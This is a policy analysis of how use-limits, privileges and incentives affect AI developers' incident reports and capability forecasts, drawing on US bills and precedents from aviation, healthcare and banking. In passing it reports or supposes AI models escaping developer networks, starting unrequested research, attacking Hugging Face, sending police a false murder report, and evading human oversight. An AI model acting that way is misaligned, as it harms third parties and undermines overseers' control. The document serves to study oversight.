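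Now suppose the regulator may not quote the report in court but may use it as a lead, which lawyers call derivative use. The regulator learns from the report which logs to demand, and proves its case 60% of the time. The expected fine for a developer that reports rises to $2.4 million, so concealment is much cheaper than reporting. A use limit that permits derivative use therefore protects the developer much less than one that forbids it.

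### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Section 2(d)(4) of the AI Incident Reporting Act, Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains two bans and three exceptions.

Subparagraph (A) bars anyone from using the report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it, or demanding it through discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. The ban also covers material that the developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report, but that phrase is narrow. When a model escapes, engineers investigate mainly to stop it from happening again, so a claimant could probably still demand their analysis. The ban protects only the company, so a prosecutor could apparently use the report against an executive or an engineer, who may be the person deciding how frankly to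 write it.

Subparagraph (B) bars federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or to bring an enforcement action against it. This ban is wider in one respect, because it applies to regulation as well as legal proceedings.

Subparagraph (C) contains the exceptions. The Secretary of Commerce and other agencies may use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety, even if the risk is not imminent. The bill uses the definition of "agency" in federal administrative law. That definition covers only federal bodies, so a state emergency office apparently could not rely on this exception.

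The government may also use a report to enforce the duty to report. Each report must give the date when the developer discovered the problem, so it can be used as evidence that the developer reported late. A developer that files 40 days after learning of an incident is 33 days past the deadline and could be fined up to $66 million, at $2 million a day. The Secretary must consider good faith when setting the fine. Even so, a developer that has missed the deadline may decide not to report at all, since it would then be fined only if somebody found out.

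Anyone involved remains liable for the underlying conduct if a claimant or prosecutor can establish liability from information obtained "independently of the report". The bill does not define that phrase or specify who must prove independence.

### One report under the bill

Suppose a developer reports that an unreleased model has begun, unprompted, to design and run its own experiments, and that this has halved the time the company needs to produce a better model. The bill requires such a report only when the developer sees possible serious implications for security or safety, so by filing one the developer in effect concedes that there is a risk. Because the first exception requires only a risk, it could apply to nearly every report about AI R&D automation.

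The agency could probably warn others. It may share the report with other federal agencies, which would be bound by the same limits. Warning rival developers would also help mitigate the risk, but the exception lifts only the limits on use, so the bill's separate protections for sensitive information and trade secrets would still apply. The agency could safely warn that models may start research that nobody requested, but it could not safely describe how this model did it.

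The use limit would probably not prevent an order to halt the model either. Such an order plainly regulates the developer, but under the bill the use limits may not restrict action to prevent a risk. The bill lets the Secretary issue orders to enforce the reporting duty but does not create a general power to stop a model, so the Secretary would need to find that power in another law, such as the one on export controls.

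It is much less clear whether the agency could write a general rule, such as a cap on automated research at every company. The rule would bind the company that filed the report, so a court might find that the government had used the report to regulate that company. A court might instead read the ban as covering only measures aimed at that company, or accept that the rule would prevent a risk. The same uncertainty applies to the bill's own regulations. Past reports would be the Secretary's best evidence for deciding which models to cover and which reportable events to add, but using them might count as regulating the companies that filed them.

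The text also leaves unclear whether the limits cover evidence that the government finds by following up on a report. The Secretary may subpoena a developer's records to check that it has complied with the reporting duty. If those records contain evidence that the developer misled its customers about its safeguards, the developer could argue that the government found them only because of the report. An official could reply that the records already existed and that the government obtained them through the subpoena, not the report.

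When American prosecutors charge someone who was compelled to testify under immunity, the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Kastigar v. United States* requires them to prove that their evidence comes from a source wholly independent of that testimony. This can be very hard. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because the trial court had not established that witnesses were unaffected by the testimony he had given Congress under immunity in televised hearings. Congress may not want to give such strong protection to AI companies that report, since a company could report early and then challenge all later evidence as tainted. But if the developer instead has to prove that officials used its report as a lead, it will rarely have the evidence to do so.

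### Two plans without a use limit

The FRONTIER Act, Representative Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House, contains no comparable use limit. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. They could sue a developer that broke the reporting rules, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take precedence.

The bill also leaves in place state laws that apply to all businesses, so a state attorney general could apparently use a confidential report to start a consumer-protection case. California's attorney general has already cited OpenAI's published reports in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. A developer would have to write each summary knowing that up to 50 state attorneys general might read it. But the public would have some protection if a federal office received alarming reports and did nothing.

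The FRONTIER Act limits what actions the government may take rather than how it may use information. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings, and a court could review it. The federal executive could not restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way. A developer would know that its report might lead to a suspension and what the government would have to prove.

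Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the regulator can use findings from a developer's filings to tighten that developer's reporting duties and to inform the next round of safety standards, which can become stricter but can never allow lower safety margins. If a developer demonstrates an unusually good safeguard, the regulator can respond by requiring more of all developers. Reporting a success could therefore add to a developer's burdens, although its rivals would share them.

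Every developer would also have to set thresholds for AI R&D automation and describe how it would respond if it reached them. In the example, a truthful filing might therefore require the company to follow its own plan for slowing down. An emergency halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

| Response to the report | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | ARI's blueprint |
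|---|---|---|---|
| Warn other developers | Probably, without company secrets | Probably, without company secrets | Probably, without company secrets |
| Halt the model | The use limit probably allows it, but the power must come from another law | Yes, if the catastrophic risk is imminent | Yes, for 72 hours, or longer through a court |
| Write a rule for all developers | Unclear | No use limit prevents it | Yes, in the next standards |
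| Use the report as a lead | Unclear | No use limit prevents it | Yes |

### Airline reports in court

American aviation limits the government's use of safety data in several ways besides the ban on using NASA's reports for enforcement. Many airlines routinely analyse data from their aircraft's recorders to find patterns such as landings that are too fast. A 2001 rule bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme of this kind in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The airline must correct the problems it finds and give the FAA aggregate data.

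This rule restrains the regulator but not the families of people killed in a crash. A 1996 law similarly lets the FAA withhold safety information that companies volunteer if disclosure would discourage them from providing more, but it did not stop claimants from demanding the same documents from airlines.

Federal courts have disagreed about whether to fill that gap. After an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, claimants asked for reports that the airline's pilots had filed under its safety programme. A court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for the reports in 1997, so claimants could get them only by showing sufficient need. In 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. A court in Kentucky refused in 2008 to recognise a privilege for Comair's reports. Pilots at either airline could not have known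 when they filed a report whether a court would recognise a privilege for it. Subparagraph (A) of Moran's bill would avoid this uncertainty for the report itself, but not for an engineer's analysis.

Aviation also has a more exact test of independence than Moran's bill. Under the airlines' Aviation Safety Action Program, according to Conklin, the FAA treats evidence as independent if nobody discovered it "pursuant to, or otherwise predicated on," a report. Examples include a whistleblower's complaint or an air traffic controller's record that a plane strayed from its airspace. An AI law could copy this wording and give equivalent examples, such as a complaint from a company whose servers a model attacked.

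Even this test leaves pilots much less protected against investigations prompted by a report than against use of the report itself. FAA policy forbids using any portion of a report to initiate enforcement, whether or not the programme's committee accepts the report. But according to Conklin, if the committee rejects a report for a reason other than crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA may use its knowledge of the event to start its own investigation.

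Despite these gaps, airlines kept contributing to the FAA's pooled data programme, which suggests that companies do not need perfect protection before they share routine data. Their participation is weaker evidence that companies would report a rare, serious incident under similar protection, because the lawsuits could be much larger.

### Hospitals' safety reports

Congress gave hospitals a much broader privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, which studies errors across many hospitals. The act keeps this analysis out of civil, criminal and administrative proceedings, with narrow exceptions. It does not protect a patient's medical records or information that the hospital keeps separately from its safety system.

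State courts have narrowed the privilege where state law also required hospitals to keep or file reports. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a patient who died after spinal surgery sought a hospital incident report. The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled that the federal privilege did not cover the kind of information that state rules required in such reports. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the court softened this position. A hospital could keep its safety analysis private if it had met its state reporting duties, and a judge would review the analysis only if it had not.

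Florida went further. Voters there had amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of medical errors. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that hospitals could not withhold reports required by state law just because they had placed them in the federal safety system. Other courts have been more protective. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to let the state's licensing department obtain Walgreens' reports of pharmacists' errors, because the company had prepared them for a patient safety organisation.

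These cases matter for AI developers, who may also have to report the same event under several laws. Suppose a developer reports an escape separately to the Secretary of Commerce under Moran's bill and to California under SB 53. The federal ban covers the report submitted under the federal law. A claimant might be able to demand the California report, because it is a separate document created for a different purpose. If both reports contain the same admissions, the federal ban would do little to protect the developer. The developer's lawyers would then have a reason to make the state report as short as the law allows. Congress could prevent this by extending the federal ban to any report of the same event that another law requires.

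The hospital cases also show why legislators hesitate to do so. A grieving family may have no other way to learn what happened, and a hospital could withhold ordinary records by labelling them as safety analysis. The victims of an AI incident would be in a similar position, because the developer would hold almost all the evidence.

### The 2015 cyber law

Moran's bill would ban the use of reports to regulate, and the closest precedent for this ban is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under that act, companies can share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, with the federal government. Federal, state and local governments may not use this information to regulate the lawful activities of any company, including the one that shared it.

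The act makes an exception that lets regulators with authority over cybersecurity use the information to help develop rules for information systems. An agency that learned from companies' reports that hackers were exploiting a particular weakness could therefore require everyone to fix it, but could not use those reports to fine a company for its lawful conduct. Moran's bill has no such exception, which is why its effect on general rules is hard to predict.

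The protections did not produce lasting participation. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's main automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that the number of participants also fell. One cause was that a major contributor, itself a federal agency, stopped sharing because of security concerns. The drop therefore shows that legal protection does not guarantee that companies will keep reporting, but not that they distrusted the use limit. These companies also had less to fear from sharing than AI developers would, since a malicious server's address reveals much less about its victim than an incident report reveals about an AI developer.

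The act now depends on temporary extensions. When it lapses, as it did for about six weeks in autumn 2025, information that companies have already shared stays protected, but anything they share during the lapse is not. An AI law with an expiry date would need a similar clause to keep earlier reports protected, and developers might still hold back reports as the date approached.

### Acting on a forecast

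Limits on use work best for reports of past events, because the government can address the continuing danger without using the report to punish the company. Forecasts don't allow this separation, because governments want them in order to act before a dangerous model exists, and some of the most useful actions would burden the developer that made the forecast. If the law forbids those actions, officials may be unable to prevent a danger they were warned about, but if it permits them, the developer has a reason to predict a later date.

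Suppose that candidly forecasting an early date raises the chance of an order against a developer's next model by five percentage points, and that the order would cost the developer $2 billion. The candid forecast then has an expected cost of $100 million. Immunity would not reduce this cost, because the developer has broken no rule. A ban on using the forecast in court would not reduce it either.

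A government can respond to a forecast in ways that don't harm the company that made it, such as stockpiling vaccines, repairing weaknesses in its own computer systems or hiring specialists. A rule that applies to every developer burdens the company but also burdens its rivals, although the company furthest ahead may reach the rule's threshold first. An order against one company's model harms that company and helps its competitors, so the prospect of such an order gives a company the greatest reason to distort its forecast.

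A law could let officials use forecasts freely to prepare, and use an aggregate forecast to justify a general rule, but forbid an order against one developer that rested only on that developer's own forecast. The agency would first have to test the model or obtain other evidence of danger. This would delay the agency, which could matter if capabilities were rising quickly. The protection would also be incomplete, because officials who had read the forecast would know which company to test first.

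Neither bill in Congress resolves this. Moran's bill protects information that developers submit under its reporting requirement. A forecast inside a required report would presumably be protected, but one that a developer volunteered separately might not be. The bill's exception for preventing risks would also let the government act on a protected forecast in almost any way that another law allowed.

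### The order against Anthropic's models

The export-control order of June 2026 shows developers how quickly the government can act. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials. The next afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, and later sent a letter placing them under export controls.

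The order barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The available evidence indicates that the government did not base the order on a voluntary disclosure by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also traces the order to the Amazon researchers' report. Before the release, Anthropic had told officials about its plans several times and tested the safeguards with the government. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected to the release. Something officials learned then may have influenced them, but nothing published shows that it did. The government has not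 released the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) judges that the legal basis was most likely a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence.

Notifying the government in advance did not protect Anthropic, so other developers might see little benefit in volunteering more. But silence would not have protected Anthropic either, since the damaging information came from another company. A developer that reports a weakness first can at least explain how serious it is. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and an outside security expert who read Amazon's report told Axios that the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not taking the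 problem seriously enough.

Moran's bill would probably not have prevented the order. Its limits on use protect a developer from having its own report used against it, and this report came from Amazon. If Amazon were also a developer covered by the bill, it might have had to report the problem, because the duty to report applies to activity related to "a covered model", not only the reporter's own models. It is unclear whether the ban on regulation would then protect Anthropic, Amazon or both. Either way, the government could have relied on the exception for preventing a risk to national security.

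The episode bears more directly on forecasts. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. A developer that predicts it will reach that level in March is also predicting when it will need the government's approval, so it has a reason to give a later date or describe the model as slightly less capable.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report any malicious activity to the government and to work with it on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant ways around its safeguards. The company now shares more information than before with the same department that shut off its models, and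 its public account of these commitments mentions no limit on how the government may use that information. Its prospectus warns investors that the government could take similar actions again, as Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was 50 pages long, and later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates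 AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

Voluntary disclosure seems to have influenced this inquiry but did not start it. According to a person with knowledge of the investigation, the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack in July (The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). A source told Reuters that the incident then made the inquiry more urgent (Infobae, *La FTC abrió una investigación sobre OpenAI, Anthropic y otras empresas*, 2026).

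Both companies later disclosed other incidents. In September OpenAI said its models had unexpectedly interacted with several government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October Anthropic reported that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder (UA.News, *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*). The FTC demanded executives' testimony later that month, but the timing alone does not show that the disclosures led to the demand. There is no public evidence that the FTC used a confidential report made to any government body.

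Developers may still become more cautious. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that companies should be responsible for the damage if they order an AI agent to test cybersecurity and the test leads to a break-in. On that view, an honest account of such a test comes close to an admission of liability. If Moran's bill had been law and OpenAI had reported the attack under it, the FTC could not have used that report against the company. It could still have demanded the logs, because OpenAI had disclosed the attack publicly and Hugging Face had its own evidence. The use limit would have mattered more for an escape that stayed within the developer's network, because the FTC might have learned of it only from the report.

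The inquiry may also affect outside evaluators. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency planned to seek testimony from METR, which both companies had asked to evaluate recent incidents. Developers may withhold sensitive material from METR if a regulator can compel METR to describe what it saw. A use limit that covers only reports to the government would not prevent this. The privilege in the 2005 patient-safety law also covers analysis held by the outside organisations that study hospitals' errors.

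## How forecasts are distorted when they have consequences

Even with immunity and limits on how its reports are used, a developer may skew its forecasts. Unlike an incident report, a forecast is a judgement, so the developer can skew it without stating anything false.

Suppose a developer asks five researchers how likely its next model is to cross a danger threshold within a year. They answer 35%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 85%, an average of 60%. An executive who wants a lower figure can submit 45% and explain, perhaps truthfully, that the researchers with the highest figures also overestimated the previous model. A rule like the safe harbour for statements to investors, which punishes only forecasts the company knew to be false, would rarely catch this.

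A developer may also have a reason to overstate its forecasts. Predicting rapid progress can help it raise money or persuade a government to speed up electricity connections for its data centres. Companies rarely have a reason to exaggerate their own incidents, but officials can't assume that every developer understates its forecasts.

### The weak reward for accuracy

A government could try to make honesty pay by grading forecasts. A common grade is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a developer believes the probability is 0.6 and reports p, its expected score is:

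0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p² = (p − 0.6)² + 0.24

The 0.24 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the developer can't change it. The other term is zero only when p is 0.6, so the developer gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

Now suppose that any report of 0.5 or more triggers a restriction that would cost the developer $50 million. Reporting 0.49 avoids the restriction and adds only 0.0121 to the developer's expected Brier score. To outweigh the $50 million, the government would have to charge more than $4 billion per point. At that rate, even an honest developer would expect to pay about $1 billion, because the outcome is uncertain.

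| What the developer believes | Added to its expected score by reporting 0.49 | Charge per point needed to outweigh $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0004 | $125 billion |
| 0.55 | 0.0036 | $13.9 billion |
| 0.60 | 0.0121 | $4.1 billion |
| 0.70 | 0.0441 | $1.1 billion |
| 0.90 | 0.1681 | $0.3 billion |

Shading a forecast costs least for developers whose belief is just above the line. If the charge were $1 billion per point, every developer with a belief between 0.5 and about 0.71 would do better to report 0.49. Officials would see reports clustered just under the line and could not tell a developer that believed 0.49 from one that believed 0.7.

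The outcome might not reveal the shading either. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the event will not happen, and if it does not, the shaded report will get a better score than the honest one would have (0.24 against 0.36).

If a restriction prevents the forecast event, a developer that honestly reported a probability of 0.6 is certain to score 0.36, where lower is better. A developer with the same belief that reported 0.49 and avoided the restriction expects to score about 0.25. The scoring therefore rewards understating the probability, even apart from the benefit of avoiding the restriction. The government could instead ask how likely the event would be without the restriction, but it could never check that forecast against an outcome for a developer it had restricted.

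Forecasts are distorted less when the consequences increase gradually. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast costs the developer $2 million, and the charge is again $1 billion per point of Brier score. The developer does best to report ten percentage points less than it believes, whether it believes 40% or 70%. Higher beliefs still produce higher reports, and an official who knew the costs could add the ten points back. An official who didn't know exactly how much each company stood to lose would still learn more than from a cluster of reports at 49%.

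The same arithmetic applies to rewards. If a forecast of at least 0.5 earned faster approval for a data centre, a developer that believed the probability was 0.4 would worsen its expected score by only 0.01 by reporting 0.5.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks face similar incentives. The Basel accords, a set of international rules, require them to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Since Basel II took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks there have been able to use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. Capital is expensive to raise, and a bank that reports a lower probability needs less of it.

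German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank reported some default estimates that determined its capital and others that did not. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares the two using the central bank's loan register, with data on 1,603 banks, 45 of which adopted the new system. For the same borrower in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they determined capital. Those estimates were too low compared with actual defaults, while the estimates that did not affect capital showed no such bias. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital the banks needed for loans under their own models by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

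The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. When a borrower's loan moved to the new system, its estimated probability of default did not change significantly, so the banks had not simply cut their existing estimates. The underestimation was worse among loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. Behn and colleagues argue that banks used the discretion the rules gave them, but do not allege outright fraud. The bias was larger under a version of the system that let banks estimate more of the inputs. Supervisors had approved every model in advance and required yearly checks, yet the bias lasted until the data ended in 2012.

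This is strong evidence that consequences change estimates, but the estimates had consequences in both groups of loans. Banks had to submit estimates for the remaining portfolios to get those models approved, which meant showing that the models worked. Some of the difference may therefore come from the reward for accuracy in those portfolios, as well as the reward for low figures in the others.

Banks often share large loans, so American supervisors collect several banks' risk estimates for the same loan. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studied 15 banks' confidential reports on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013, comparing each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

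The banks with the least capital tended to report the lowest risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate of a borrower's probability of default was 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of weakly and strongly capitalised banks differed by up to one percentage point, which could change a typical loan's weight in the capital calculation by a third. The effect was larger for privately held borrowers, for which there was less public information to check the banks' estimates against.

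These comparisons do not show which bank was right about a borrower. Weaker banks might be more optimistic and hold less capital for that reason, but a lasting difference in attitude would not explain why the pattern also appeared when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. The weaker banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged, so the estimates apparently left out information that the banks used to set those rates.

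Trading losses provide a faster check. Banks report their "value at risk", a daily loss they should exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from 16 banks between 2002 and 2013. On average, the banks exceeded their reported figure 0.54 times a quarter, close to the expected rate. But when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it exceeded the figure 1.17 more times during that quarter. Begley and colleagues calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, such a bank was under-reporting its risk by about 20%.

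In late 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more excess losses, so the reports were least reliable when supervisors most needed them. A bank that is short of capital benefits immediately from reporting a low figure, while any penalty comes later and only if its losses reveal that the figure was too low. An AI developer that urgently needs to raise money could be similarly tempted to skew a forecast in whichever direction helps. However, the trading figures came from the banks' public filings, so the banks may also have been trying to reassure investors.

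Supervisors penalise a bank according to how often its losses exceed the figure it reported. Up to four such losses in a year bring no extra scrutiny, but a fifth brings closer supervision and a higher capital requirement. Banks on course to stay below this threshold averaged 0.28 excess losses in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for banks on course to cross it. Begley and colleagues conclude that banks still below the threshold report cautiously to stay there, while those that expect to cross it anyway have less to lose by under-reporting. The 2.38 average comes from only 24 observations, and some of those banks may just have had poor models, but the result suggests that a threshold based on measured losses can make companies more careful, at least until they cross it.

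### Forecasters with a reputation to protect

Economists rarely face regulation because of the forecasts they publish, but wanting to appear well informed can still distort those forecasts, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster's own research points to 4%. If both deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 3%. An audience that assumes honesty would infer from a forecast of 3% that the research pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so expects to look more skilled if the audience thinks the research pointed to 3%. The forecaster can give that impression by publishing a forecast of 2.5%.

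An audience that understands this temptation stops taking the number literally. In the theory, the audience can then tell whether the forecaster's research supports a number above or below the general view, but not exactly how far above or below.

Competition instead pushes forecasters away from the consensus. If only the most accurate forecaster wins attention, someone who agrees with the crowd has to share any success, so forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate whatever makes their forecasts different. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) tested both theories on 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* collected between 1972 and 2004. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, twice the 0.13 that honest forecasting would have implied. That favours the competition theory, although overconfidence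 could produce the same pattern.

If reputation distorts forecasts, anonymity might help. Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* studied stock analysts whom the financial company Thomson Reuters had made anonymous. Their forecasts of company earnings became less optimistic and more accurate than those of analysts who kept their names. The effect was stronger for analysts whom readers could not easily identify in other ways. Anonymity would probably help less with frontier AI developers, because there are only about five of them and they would be easier to identify.

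Evidence from economic surveys is more mixed. Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* found that forecasters in the *Business Week* survey made more extreme and less accurate predictions as they became established. Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on an anonymous survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got contradictory results. Stark pointed to a difference in the surveys' methods that could account for both findings, so the contrast may not be due to anonymity. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts varied more in the anonymous survey than in the named one, the opposite of what we would expect if anonymity stopped people from exaggerating.

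A likely reason is that forecasters don't prepare a separate, franker forecast for the anonymous survey. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) presents evidence that the roughly 40 participants give the survey the same numbers they give their public audiences, out of convenience. Their forecasts gave too little weight to information everyone had and too much to their own. The same test showed no such bias in the forecasts that the Federal Reserve's staff prepare for its own decisions and keep private for five years. The Federal Reserve differs from private forecasters in many ways, so the delay in publication may not be the reason. But its staff had little to gain from standing out, and the people who received the forecasts wanted to use them to make good decisions.

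### What carries over to AI developers

The American loan reports show that confidentiality does not ensure candour when the recipient controls the consequences. The banks' reports were confidential, but supervisors could use the estimates in them to set capital requirements. A developer that reports confidentially to an agency with power over its next model is in much the same position.

The bank studies don't show how large the bias would be in AI. Banks estimate the risk of thousands of loans, many borrowers default or repay within a few years, and several banks may assess the same borrower. A developer makes a few forecasts about its own models, and no other company can assess those models as well. Officials would have much less evidence for detecting shading, so a developer might shade more than a bank would. But a company may find it harder to quietly adjust a forecast from a small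 group of researchers who care about safety than to adjust the settings of a risk model.

Unlike an economist forecasting growth, a developer can also influence whether its forecast comes true. For example, a developer that gave a low chance of crossing a threshold by June can postpone the decisive test until July. The forecast has arguably done some good if the developer also slows the model's development. But if it postpones only the test, the model could cross the threshold by June without the official being warned, and the forecast would still look accurate.

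The surveys of economists suggest that a developer might send officials the same figure it gives investors. Using one figure would be convenient, and it would also reduce the developer's legal risk. Suppose its chief executive has said publicly that AI will do all of the company's research by 2028. If a confidential report gave this a much lower probability than the statement implied, investors who obtained the report could use it to argue that the company had misled them.

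Marinovic and colleagues also modelled forecasters whose audience rewards optimism. In their model, the bias grows with the quality of the forecasters' private information and shrinks as public information improves. Developers know far more than outsiders about their unreleased systems, so the model implies that a reward for optimism could distort their forecasts substantially. This is a reason to publish more measurements, as IFP recommends, even if forecasts remain confidential.

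Averaging the developers' forecasts would not necessarily remove the bias. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that exaggeration made the economists' average more precise, because it put more private information into the average while individual errors cancelled out. But if five developers all fear the same restriction, they will all report lower forecasts than they believe, and their average will be too low.

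### Attaching consequences to measured facts

A government can avoid the worst distortions if no penalty, licence or subsidy depends automatically on a forecast. It can tie these consequences to facts instead, such as a model's score on a hacking test, the computing power used to train it or the failure of a safeguard. Officials can then use forecasts to judge when to expect those facts. The EU's code of practice follows this approach only in part, because it ties safeguards to risk tiers but also requires a company to act early on an unacceptable risk it foresees.

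| What happens | Reason to shade the forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of 0.5 or more triggers a restriction | Very strong just above the line | Reports cluster below the line |
| A forecast of 0.5 or more triggers an inspection | Weaker, but still present | Officials may inspect the wrong companies |
| Officials test every developer on a fixed schedule | Weak | Tests cost more and may miss a sudden change |
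| A measured result triggers a restriction | Weak | The result may come too late, or the developer may manipulate it |

A developer may understate its forecast to avoid even a mild consequence. If an inspection cost the developer only $1 million, the government would have to charge about $83 million per point of Brier score to make a developer that believed the probability was 0.6 report honestly. Testing every developer regularly removes most of this problem, because a developer can't avoid the test by giving a low forecast.

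Developers can also manipulate measurements. They might avoid a test they expect the model to fail, or stop improving its score just below the limit. But an inspector can repeat a test or examine the model, which isn't possible with a judgement that a company's managers made six months earlier. The bank supervisors' rule on excess trading losses had a similar advantage because it counted actual losses.

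### The case for acting on forecasts

Collecting a forecast seems pointless if officials are not allowed to act on it. Measurements may also come too late, because a model could acquire a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for, or do serious damage before anyone has finished testing it.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation. Several AI models from different makers would read each developer's code, training runs and research notes, and estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months. If the probability became too high, the developer would have to pause until it fell. The proposal defines each disaster precisely, which leaves less room to distort a forecast by changing what it means. One example is a biological incident that kills at least a million people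 by a fixed date and to which a named model contributed substantially.

The developer does not write the forecast, so it cannot choose a figure just below the threshold. It could still hide documents, or tell its researchers to write their notes with the evaluators in mind. Abaluck proposes audits, with civil and criminal penalties for wilful concealment. These rules would be easier to enforce than rules against dishonest forecasts, because an investigator can more easily prove that a company withheld a document than that it disbelieved its own forecast.

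The proposal depends on how well the evaluators can predict. In June 2026 Abaluck found that the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the median member of the public, and less accurate than people with a proven forecasting record. Abaluck would first test the AI forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Success on those would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence that they can predict disasters that have never happened.

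Officials can also act on a developer's forecast without restricting the developer. Suppose a programme of vaccines and protective equipment costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of damage if a dangerous capability arrived within a year. It is worthwhile if the chance of that arrival is above 20%. Officials who guessed 10% would not fund it. If a candid forecast of 60% persuaded them to, the expected benefit would be $2 billion after costs, and the developer would lose nothing by being honest.

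This kind of preparation works less well against loss of control. If a developer expects its next model to evade human oversight, the most useful response may be to delay the model or improve the company's internal safeguards. A government could hardly promise to ignore such a forecast, and developers would not believe the promise even if the law barred regulators from using the forecast.

A government can more credibly promise that no particular number will automatically trigger an order. Developers would still have some reason to understate their forecasts, because a higher figure would make intervention more likely. But they would have no threshold to stay under, so a developer whose real estimate was 70% would probably still report a higher figure than one whose real estimate was 40%.

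## How a government can test whether a report is candid

Officials can check a developer's forecasts against later events, or against the company's spending, records and staff. They can also send inspectors or rely on outside evaluators. All of these checks work better on facts than on forecasts.

### Track records

Suppose a developer believes that each of several events has a probability of 0.6 but reports 0.49. If its beliefs are accurate, about 60% of the events will happen, not the 49% its reports imply. With n independent questions, chance typically moves the observed share by √(0.49 × 0.51 / n), the standard error. The gap of 0.11 reaches two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out luck, at about 83 questions.

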